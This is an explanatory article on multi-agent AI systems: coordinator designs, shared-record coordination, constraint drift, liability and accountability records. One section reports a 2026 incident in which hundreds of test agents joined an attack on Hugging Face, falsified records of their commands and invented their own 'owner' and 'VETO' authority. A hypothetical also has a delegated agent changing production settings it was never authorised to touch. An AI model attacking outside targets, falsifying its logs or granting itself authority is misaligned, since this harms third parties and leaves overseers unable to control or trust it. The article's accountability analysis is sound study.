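Reliability is the gap between the forecasts and how often the events happen, so lower is better. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. If half of the answers are yes, a team that always says 50% has perfect reliability but no resolution. An overconfident team could have the same total score with good resolution but poor reliability.

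Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted in advance which fault each arrangement would show. This is useful because a designer could choose an arrangement by the kind of error it tends to make. Three of the five predictions were in the right direction, but two or three would have been right by luck if each had an even chance. Only the consensus-based arrangement looked clearly different from the others, but no pairwise difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

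The study is therefore more useful for its method than as evidence for or against coordinators. Switching off web search also removed the work coordinators seem best at dividing: reading many sources at once.

### Anthropic and Cognition

In 2025, two companies that build agents seemed to reach opposite conclusions about multi-agent systems. Anthropic built a research system in which a lead agent delegates to workers. Glasp's *Agents as Teammates* reports that this system beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal tests. This is a relative gain, as a rise from 40% to 76% would be. Walden Yan, co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against such systems in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025).

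Yan's main objection was that agents lose context when they divide a task. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), based on a session with him, compares this to a game of telephone and uses the example of a clone of the video game Flappy Bird. Suppose one agent draws the bird and another draws the background. If neither knows which style the other chose, the parts may not fit together, even if each is well made. A coordinator could specify the style in advance, but it would also have to foresee the bird's size, its speed and every other choice that affects both parts. A single agent would have all those choices in its own history. The summary *Cognition / Devin* states Yan's principle as sharing full traces between agents, not just individual messages.

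According to eChai Ventures' *AI agents*, both companies accept that agents with partial context make conflicting decisions, and that multi-agent systems use roughly 15 times as many tokens. Their positions differ mainly because they had different work in mind. Two agents can read different filings without interfering with each other, but two agents that edit the same program can easily break each other's code. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on code did worse than one alone.

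Cognition revised its position in April 2026. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan describes what the company has since found to work, which it summarises as a narrower class of systems where several agents "contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". Only one agent changes the code, while others may research, advise or review. ZenML reports that Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, and that 58% of them are severe. This doesn't show that a separate reviewer was necessary, because the coding agent might have found the same bugs on a second look. The company also runs hierarchies of agents on tasks that last a week, although it still finds it hard to train models to delegate and communicate well.

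Keeping one writer also helps accountability. An investigator who finds a bad line of code knows which agent wrote it and can check whether a reviewer warned against it. The writer doesn't have to be the coordinator. If one agent plans and another writes, an investigator can still tell which of them did what.

### Replacing the coordinator with a shared record

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ScaleMAS, a system with no coordinator. All agents have the same prompt and no roles. Each agent can publish a message to a shared store, search the store, or open a particular message, but agents never message each other directly or assign work. A message contains the subtask, the result, a short rationale and references to whatever the work built on.

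A search returns only a fixed number of messages, so an agent's reading doesn't grow with the size of the group. The ranking depends partly on the words in the search and partly on a weight $s$, which starts at zero. Each time a new message cites an old one, the old message's weight rises:

$$s \leftarrow s + \alpha(1 - s)$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.2, the first citation would raise the weight to 0.2 and the second to 0.36. All weights also shrink a little at every step, so a message gradually loses priority once agents stop using it.

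With Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, increasing the number of agents from one to 16 raised accuracy on web research from 38.1% to 65.3%. On a test of finding planted contradictions in software documentation, the same increase raised accuracy from 4.1% to 29.4%, and 128 agents reached 50.9%. Debating agents and agents with an ordinary shared context never exceeded 7% on that test. On mathematical proofs, ScaleMAS levelled off just below 60% after about 16 agents.

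Some of the gain comes from keeping notes rather than from sharing them. Four agents scored 38.0% on web research without a store, 46.8% when each could read only its own messages, and 55.1% when they could read everyone's. The contradiction test also doesn't penalise false reports, which favours large groups that report more pairs. But that can't be the whole explanation, because agents working separately improved less as their number grew.

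ScaleMAS was also much less fragile than AOrchestra, a system with a coordinator. Qi and colleagues made each agent randomly miss some of its steps. When agents missed 20% of their steps, AOrchestra lost more than half of its score. Eight ScaleMAS agents that missed 80% still solved 22% of the proofs, compared with 2% for one agent. This is a harsh test of a coordinator, because a developer would normally save its ledger and restart it. AOrchestra is also a weaker design than one that checks and revises as it goes, because its workers report back only once.

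In ScaleMAS, it is easy to trace where a claim came from but hard to say which agent should have caught a mistake. Agents don't see who wrote a message, but the system records it, and an investigator can follow the references back from the final answer. However, no agent has a duty to publish what it finds, so an agent that finds the right filing and doesn't share it breaks no rule. Citations can also spread an error. If two agents build on a mistaken "2024 revenue: $32 million", that message will rank higher for the next agent that searches. In the web research test, messages that named a correct source received about twice as many citations on average as those that named another document. This is somewhat reassuring, but a plausible wrong figure could still be cited often.

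### How coordinators fail

When the coordinator's plan is bad, competent workers can make things worse by following it. If the coordinator mistakenly decides that the revenue question is about a subsidiary, the retriever will find the subsidiary's filing, the calculator will divide correctly, and the checker will confirm that the figures match. The answer will be well documented but wrong. At least one worker should therefore see the user's original question and be allowed to object to the plan.

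The best available model may be more useful as a worker than as the coordinator. Kim and colleagues tested three pairs of models, each with a strong and a weak model, using one as coordinator and the other for the workers, then swapping them. All three pairs did better on web browsing when the workers used the strong model. The differences were small (2 to 5 percentage points), but they are a reason to doubt that a strong coordinator can make up for weak workers. If a web agent misreads a table, its coordinator has to reason from incorrect data.

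A coordinator can also lose details that its workers found. In the earlier customer discount case, the coordinator received the conditions but never passed them on. Magentic-One's workers also clear their histories whenever the plan changes. If the web agent had learned that a site's table lists the newest year first, it loses that knowledge unless the coordinator wrote it down. The harness should save the cleared histories, since an investigator may need them even if the agents don't.

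A single coordinator becomes a bottleneck in a large team. If each worker returns 2,000 tokens in each of five rounds, the coordinator reads 30,000 tokens with three workers and 1.28 million with 128. Shorter reports would reduce the reading but lose more detail. Adding a second layer of coordinators would divide the reading among them, at the risk of losing information in another handoff.

The last problem is that the coordinator may be blamed for almost every failure. It acts first, chooses every worker and writes every instruction, so a different instruction would nearly always have prevented the failure. If the retriever reads the wrong column of a table, for example, the coordinator could have told it to read the column headed 2024. If leaving this out counts as a mistake, then under the earliest-error rule the coordinator is at fault for the retriever's misreading. Almost every failed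 run would produce the same finding, which would be of little use to someone trying to repair the system.

The coordinator therefore needs a role contract as much as the workers do. The contract might require it to assign every part of the request, pass on all limits unchanged, and reject any figure without a source. An investigator should judge the coordinator only on what was in its history at the time. If the retriever wrongly reported $32 million for 2024 and cited page 41, a coordinator without access to the filing could not have detected the error. The coordinator would be at fault if it had received two different figures for 2024 and used one without asking about the difference.

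### Choosing an arrangement

A sensible first step is to give one agent the whole task and measure how often it succeeds. If it succeeds at least about half the time, a better model or a separate check will probably help more than a team. One agent is also the best choice when each step depends on the one before, as in planning, or when the result is a single piece of work whose parts must fit together. The revenue question also suits one agent, which can find the two figures and divide them. A checker on a different model can then compare the figures with the filing.

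A coordinator is worth trying when agents can work on parts of a task separately but someone must combine the results, such as in a report on a merger that covers news, filings and debt. It is more useful if workers need different permissions, or if the owner will have to explain afterwards why the team did what it did. It is less useful if it has to explain so much to each worker that it might as well do the work itself. Before adopting a coordinator, a developer should compare it with a single agent that makes several attempts for the same money.

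Peers or a shared record suit broad searches where nobody knows which part matters, such as looking for contradictions across thousands of pages. They also make sense when there are too many agents for one coordinator to read all their output, or when agents often crash. But in these designs no agent has to make sure the answer is right. A designer can correct this by making one agent responsible for checking and submitting the final answer, without having it direct the search.

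## Which person or organisation answers for what the agents did?

Suppose the report with the wrong growth rate reaches a bank, which relies on it to make a loan and loses $90,000. An investigator reads the trace and finds that the retriever copied the 2023 figure. The developer now knows what to repair, but the retriever is software and can't compensate the bank, so the question of which person or organisation is liable remains open.

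Several people might have to answer to the bank. One employee wrote the retriever's role, another let the team send out reports without human review, and a third approved this run. Another company supplied the model. An investigation has to identify all of them as well as the agents, but a trace may list only the agents.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes four kinds of remedy: correcting the error, punishing those responsible, compensating the victim and preventing a repetition. Of these, an agent can only correct the error, by sending a new report. Withdrawing the agent's permissions protects the next customer, but this is closer to a repair than a punishment. Only someone with the authority to change the system can prevent a repetition.

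### Liability for choosing and supervising agents

In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) treat liability as a principal-agent problem, in which a person or firm (the principal) delegates a task to an agent. They use US law and mostly hypothetical cases, because companies had not yet deployed LLM-based agents widely.

A firm can be liable for *negligent selection* if it chose an agent without reasonable care, for instance by giving the retrieval job to a model it had never tested on financial tables. It can be liable for *negligent supervision* if it did not monitor the agent properly. Both depend on the firm's own conduct, whereas *vicarious liability* makes a firm answer for harm that its agent causes while doing the assigned job, sometimes even when the agent departed from its instructions.

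If a coordinator chooses the workers, Gabison and Xian think the question is more likely to be about supervision than selection. The firm therefore can't escape responsibility for a bad retriever just because the coordinator picked it. How much supervision is reasonable depends on the risk. An agent that designs a public library and orders the building materials needs more supervision than one that books a holiday.

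Gabison and Xian call task allocation the principal's most important decision. A firm must judge which tasks it can delegate and to what kind of agent, often without knowing how well each agent will perform. Worker agents are also harder to monitor than the coordinating agent, because people may deal only with the coordinator.

The supplier may be liable as well. If a court treats the agent as a product, it will usually hold the supplier liable for harm from a defect, however careful the supplier was. If it treats the agent as a service, the victim usually has to show that the supplier did not take reasonable care.

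Unclear roles could make these cases more expensive for a supplier that did nothing wrong. Suppose three companies supplied the agents that produced the bank's report. If a court can't separate their contributions, Gabison and Xian expect it to apply *joint and several liability*, which would let the bank recover the full $90,000 from any one of them. A court may also infer carelessness from the harm itself if the system is too opaque to examine. An unreadable trace could therefore be worse for a firm than a detailed one that a victim might use against it.

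The comparison with human agents is imperfect because US agency law requires the agent to agree to the relationship, and Gabison and Xian accept that current language models can't genuinely do so. Claims about selection and supervision are probably less affected by this problem than vicarious liability claims, because a court can examine the firm's conduct without deciding whether the model was legally its agent.

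They analyse only one real case in detail, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two lawyers relied on court cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge punished the lawyers and their firm. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, bore no responsibility, because the lawyers had the duty to give the court accurate information. The court could decide who answered for the error without finding out why the model had made it.

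### What an account must contain

Someone must be able to explain an agent's conduct before anyone can judge it. Cranefield and Oren call the obligation to give such an account on demand *answerability*. The person or agent who asks for the account can question it, then reach a judgment and choose a remedy.

This requires records made before the failure. For each task, Cranefield and Oren want the agent to keep the relevant facts at each decision, the options it considered, the one it chose and why, and the result. The retriever's record would include the page it had open, the columns it might have used, why it chose one, and the figure it sent. A model asked for its reasons afterwards writes new text, which may be plausible but wrong, so the reasons should be logged when the decision is made. Cranefield and Oren acknowledge that there may be no provably correct amount for an agent to keep.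 Detailed logs can also expose information about other customers.

They illustrate the process with a fictional earthquake. A robot delivering supplies meets an unmapped obstacle, and the human operator asks why it didn't request a new aerial survey. Its rules allowed a request only if its map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The robot had followed its rules, so the operator changes them.

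The operator also orders drones to map the area more often and postpones their maintenance to make time for it. Several drones then stop working. A supervisor investigates and finds that the operator never asked a maintenance technician about the likely effects. The supervisor can trace the failures to a human decision because they can question the operator as well as examine the machines.

Cranefield and Oren deliberately leave aside accountability within the organisations that build and deploy AI, but they mention a business tool that helps here. A RACI matrix lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each activity. Several people may do the work, but only one is accountable for it. A firm could likewise name one human owner for each task it gives to agents. (This wouldn't limit whom the bank could sue.)

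### How authority widens and its justification disappears

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* uses the term *constraint drift* for cases where a safety rule stops, during a run, controlling the action that matters, even though the rule may still be in the original prompt.

Limits on what agents are allowed to do can get lost as they delegate, as the spending limit did in the earlier contract example. Suppose an engineer asks a coordinator to find out why customers can't log in. The coordinator is allowed to read the production settings but not change them. It tells a debugging agent to "sort out the settings problem", and the debugging agent tells a third agent to apply a fix. The third agent changes the settings for every customer, although the engineer never authorised any changes.

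If $S_k$ is the set of actions allowed at the $k$th delegation, each set should fit inside the one before:

$$S_0 \supseteq S_1 \supseteq S_2$$

Here $S_0$ allows only reading, while $S_2$ includes writing. The paper proposes tying each permission to a particular agent, task, scope, budget and expiry time, and to the permission it came from. Before a critical action, software would estimate the action's effects and block it if they exceeded that scope.

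*Accountability drift* occurs when the log records an action but not the authority or evidence that would justify it. For example, the log might show that the third agent changed the settings at 14:02 but not which permission it used or why it thought the change was necessary. The investigator knows which agent acted, but can't tell whether the engineer authorised a bad change or the agents exceeded their authority.

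The proposed log therefore covers the agent, the action, its permission, the evidence, the decision to allow or block it, the reason and the time. To make tampering detectable, it links the entries. If $e_t$ is an entry and $H$ is a function that turns any text into a short code, the log's running code becomes

$$r_{t+1} = H(r_t \parallel H(e_t))$$

Changing an old entry would change every later code. However, the entries contain only codes for the action, permission and evidence, so the owner must keep the originals too. The method also protects entries equally whether they are true or false.

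A test on 4,979 recorded runs supports part of the design. A simplified version checked messages and memory for sensitive information, and the share of runs that exposed any fell from 68.9% to 5.7%. But the test left out delegation, and no experiment has so far shown that the delegation checks work. The agents also had no chance to react when the software removed information.

### The minimum record for each delegation

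The login example shows what an investigator needs to get from an action back to a person. This is an invented record for the last delegation, D3:

| Field | Entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who delegated to whom | Debugging agent to repair agent, under D2 | Nobody can follow the chain back to the original request |
| Scope | Read the production settings; change nothing; expires at 18:00 | Nobody can tell whether the action exceeded the agent's authority |
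| Evidence | Error log from the login service | Nobody can judge whether the delegation was reasonable at the time |
| Human owner | Maria Lopez, login team | The chain ends at an agent |

The constraint-drift paper covers the first three fields but not the human owner. The harness should fill in the owner, as it does the sender of a message. The owner should stay the same along the chain unless another person agrees to take over. Cranefield and Oren describe earlier work in which an agent could be accountable only for goals it had explicitly accepted, and the same rule seems fair for people.

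Who has to answer depends on what these records show. If Lopez's original request allowed changes to the settings, she has to explain why. If her request allowed only reading but D3 allowed writing, whoever built the system has to explain why a delegation could grant more access than the original request. If D3 also allowed only reading, as in the table, someone must explain why the software let the repair agent write anyway.

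Each run also needs a record of who approved it, which model version it used, and who wrote each role contract. A firm could store these details once and have every delegation refer to them.

### Tracing agents after the Hugging Face attack

About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test found a shared message board, and in July 2026 about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how hard it was to reconstruct who did what.

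About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same unreleased model. They chose their own names, and one accidentally impersonated another and set off an action. Some agents later began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even a valid signature showed only that the sender held a particular key.

The agents also delegated work to one another. One coordinator sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of their work to other agents. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that started with this coordinator.

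At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. These covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI later supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. They linked another six to a likely agent.

This is much better than the automated methods do on failed runs, but finding a message's author is easier than finding the decisive error. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated these from moments when an agent had seen a clock. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their commands, mostly in small and obvious tests. One agent came across messages that it didn't remember sending and couldn't have explained, because a reset had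 erased part of its history.

The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they left most of it to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. METR is therefore less confident in its findings than it would be about a simpler incident.

The agents had invented their own rules of authority, with words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "owner". One agent announced a risky proposal, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Their silence, even if accurately logged, was not permission from OpenAI. An "owner" on the message board was another agent. Tracing these delegations back would lead to the agent that started the work, not to a person who had approved it.

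OpenAI had trained the models and launched the test, so the 1,300 transcripts weren't needed to identify the responsible organisation. It is harder to tell which human decisions mattered. OpenAI had paused some evaluations after an outage earlier that month and approved a restart on 7 July, the day before the message board appeared. A delegation record would show who approved the restart and what evidence they had. The investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the safeguards were adequate. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations, which could take weeks or months, to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour.

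Gabison and Xian limited their analysis to systems of up to tens of agents with detailed roles, because they didn't expect much larger ones to become practical soon. They warned that larger systems would more often have vague roles and that assigning liability would require more knowledge of how the system had been used. The July incident suggests that investigators may need methods for large groups of agents sooner than Gabison and Xian expected, although it was not an ordinary deployment.

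### Can blaming an agent protect its designers?

A detailed finding about an agent can give a firm a convenient excuse, because a more precise finding may seem like a more complete explanation. After the bank's loss, the firm could truthfully announce that the retriever had misread a table and that it had replaced the retriever. This might satisfy people who would otherwise ask why the firm sent financial reports to a bank without human review.

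Gabison and Xian argue that placing liability only on the coordinator gives nobody a reason to improve the workers. Placing all the blame on a worker could likewise leave the coordinator's design unchanged.

The best reply is that people write the role contracts and decide to rely on the agents. If the retriever followed its contract and the bank still lost money, the contract's author has to explain the contract. If the retriever broke it, whoever chose to rely on that agent without an adequate check has to explain that choice. These questions are often more specific than "why did the system fail?" The lawyers in *Mata* couldn't escape punishment by blaming ChatGPT.

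This reply works only if the firm records who wrote each role and an outsider can see the records. It is also weaker when software writes the roles during a run, as CaptainAgent does. In that case, the person who approved using the software should answer for the roles it writes. Gabison and Xian see no difference in liability between fixed and changing roles, so a firm probably couldn't defend itself by saying that software wrote them.

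Naming an author can also shift blame onto the wrong person. A junior employee may have written the retriever's prompt but had no say over the model, the deadline or the decision to skip human review. The firm should therefore record the author and the owner separately, and the owner should be someone who had the power to stop the run.
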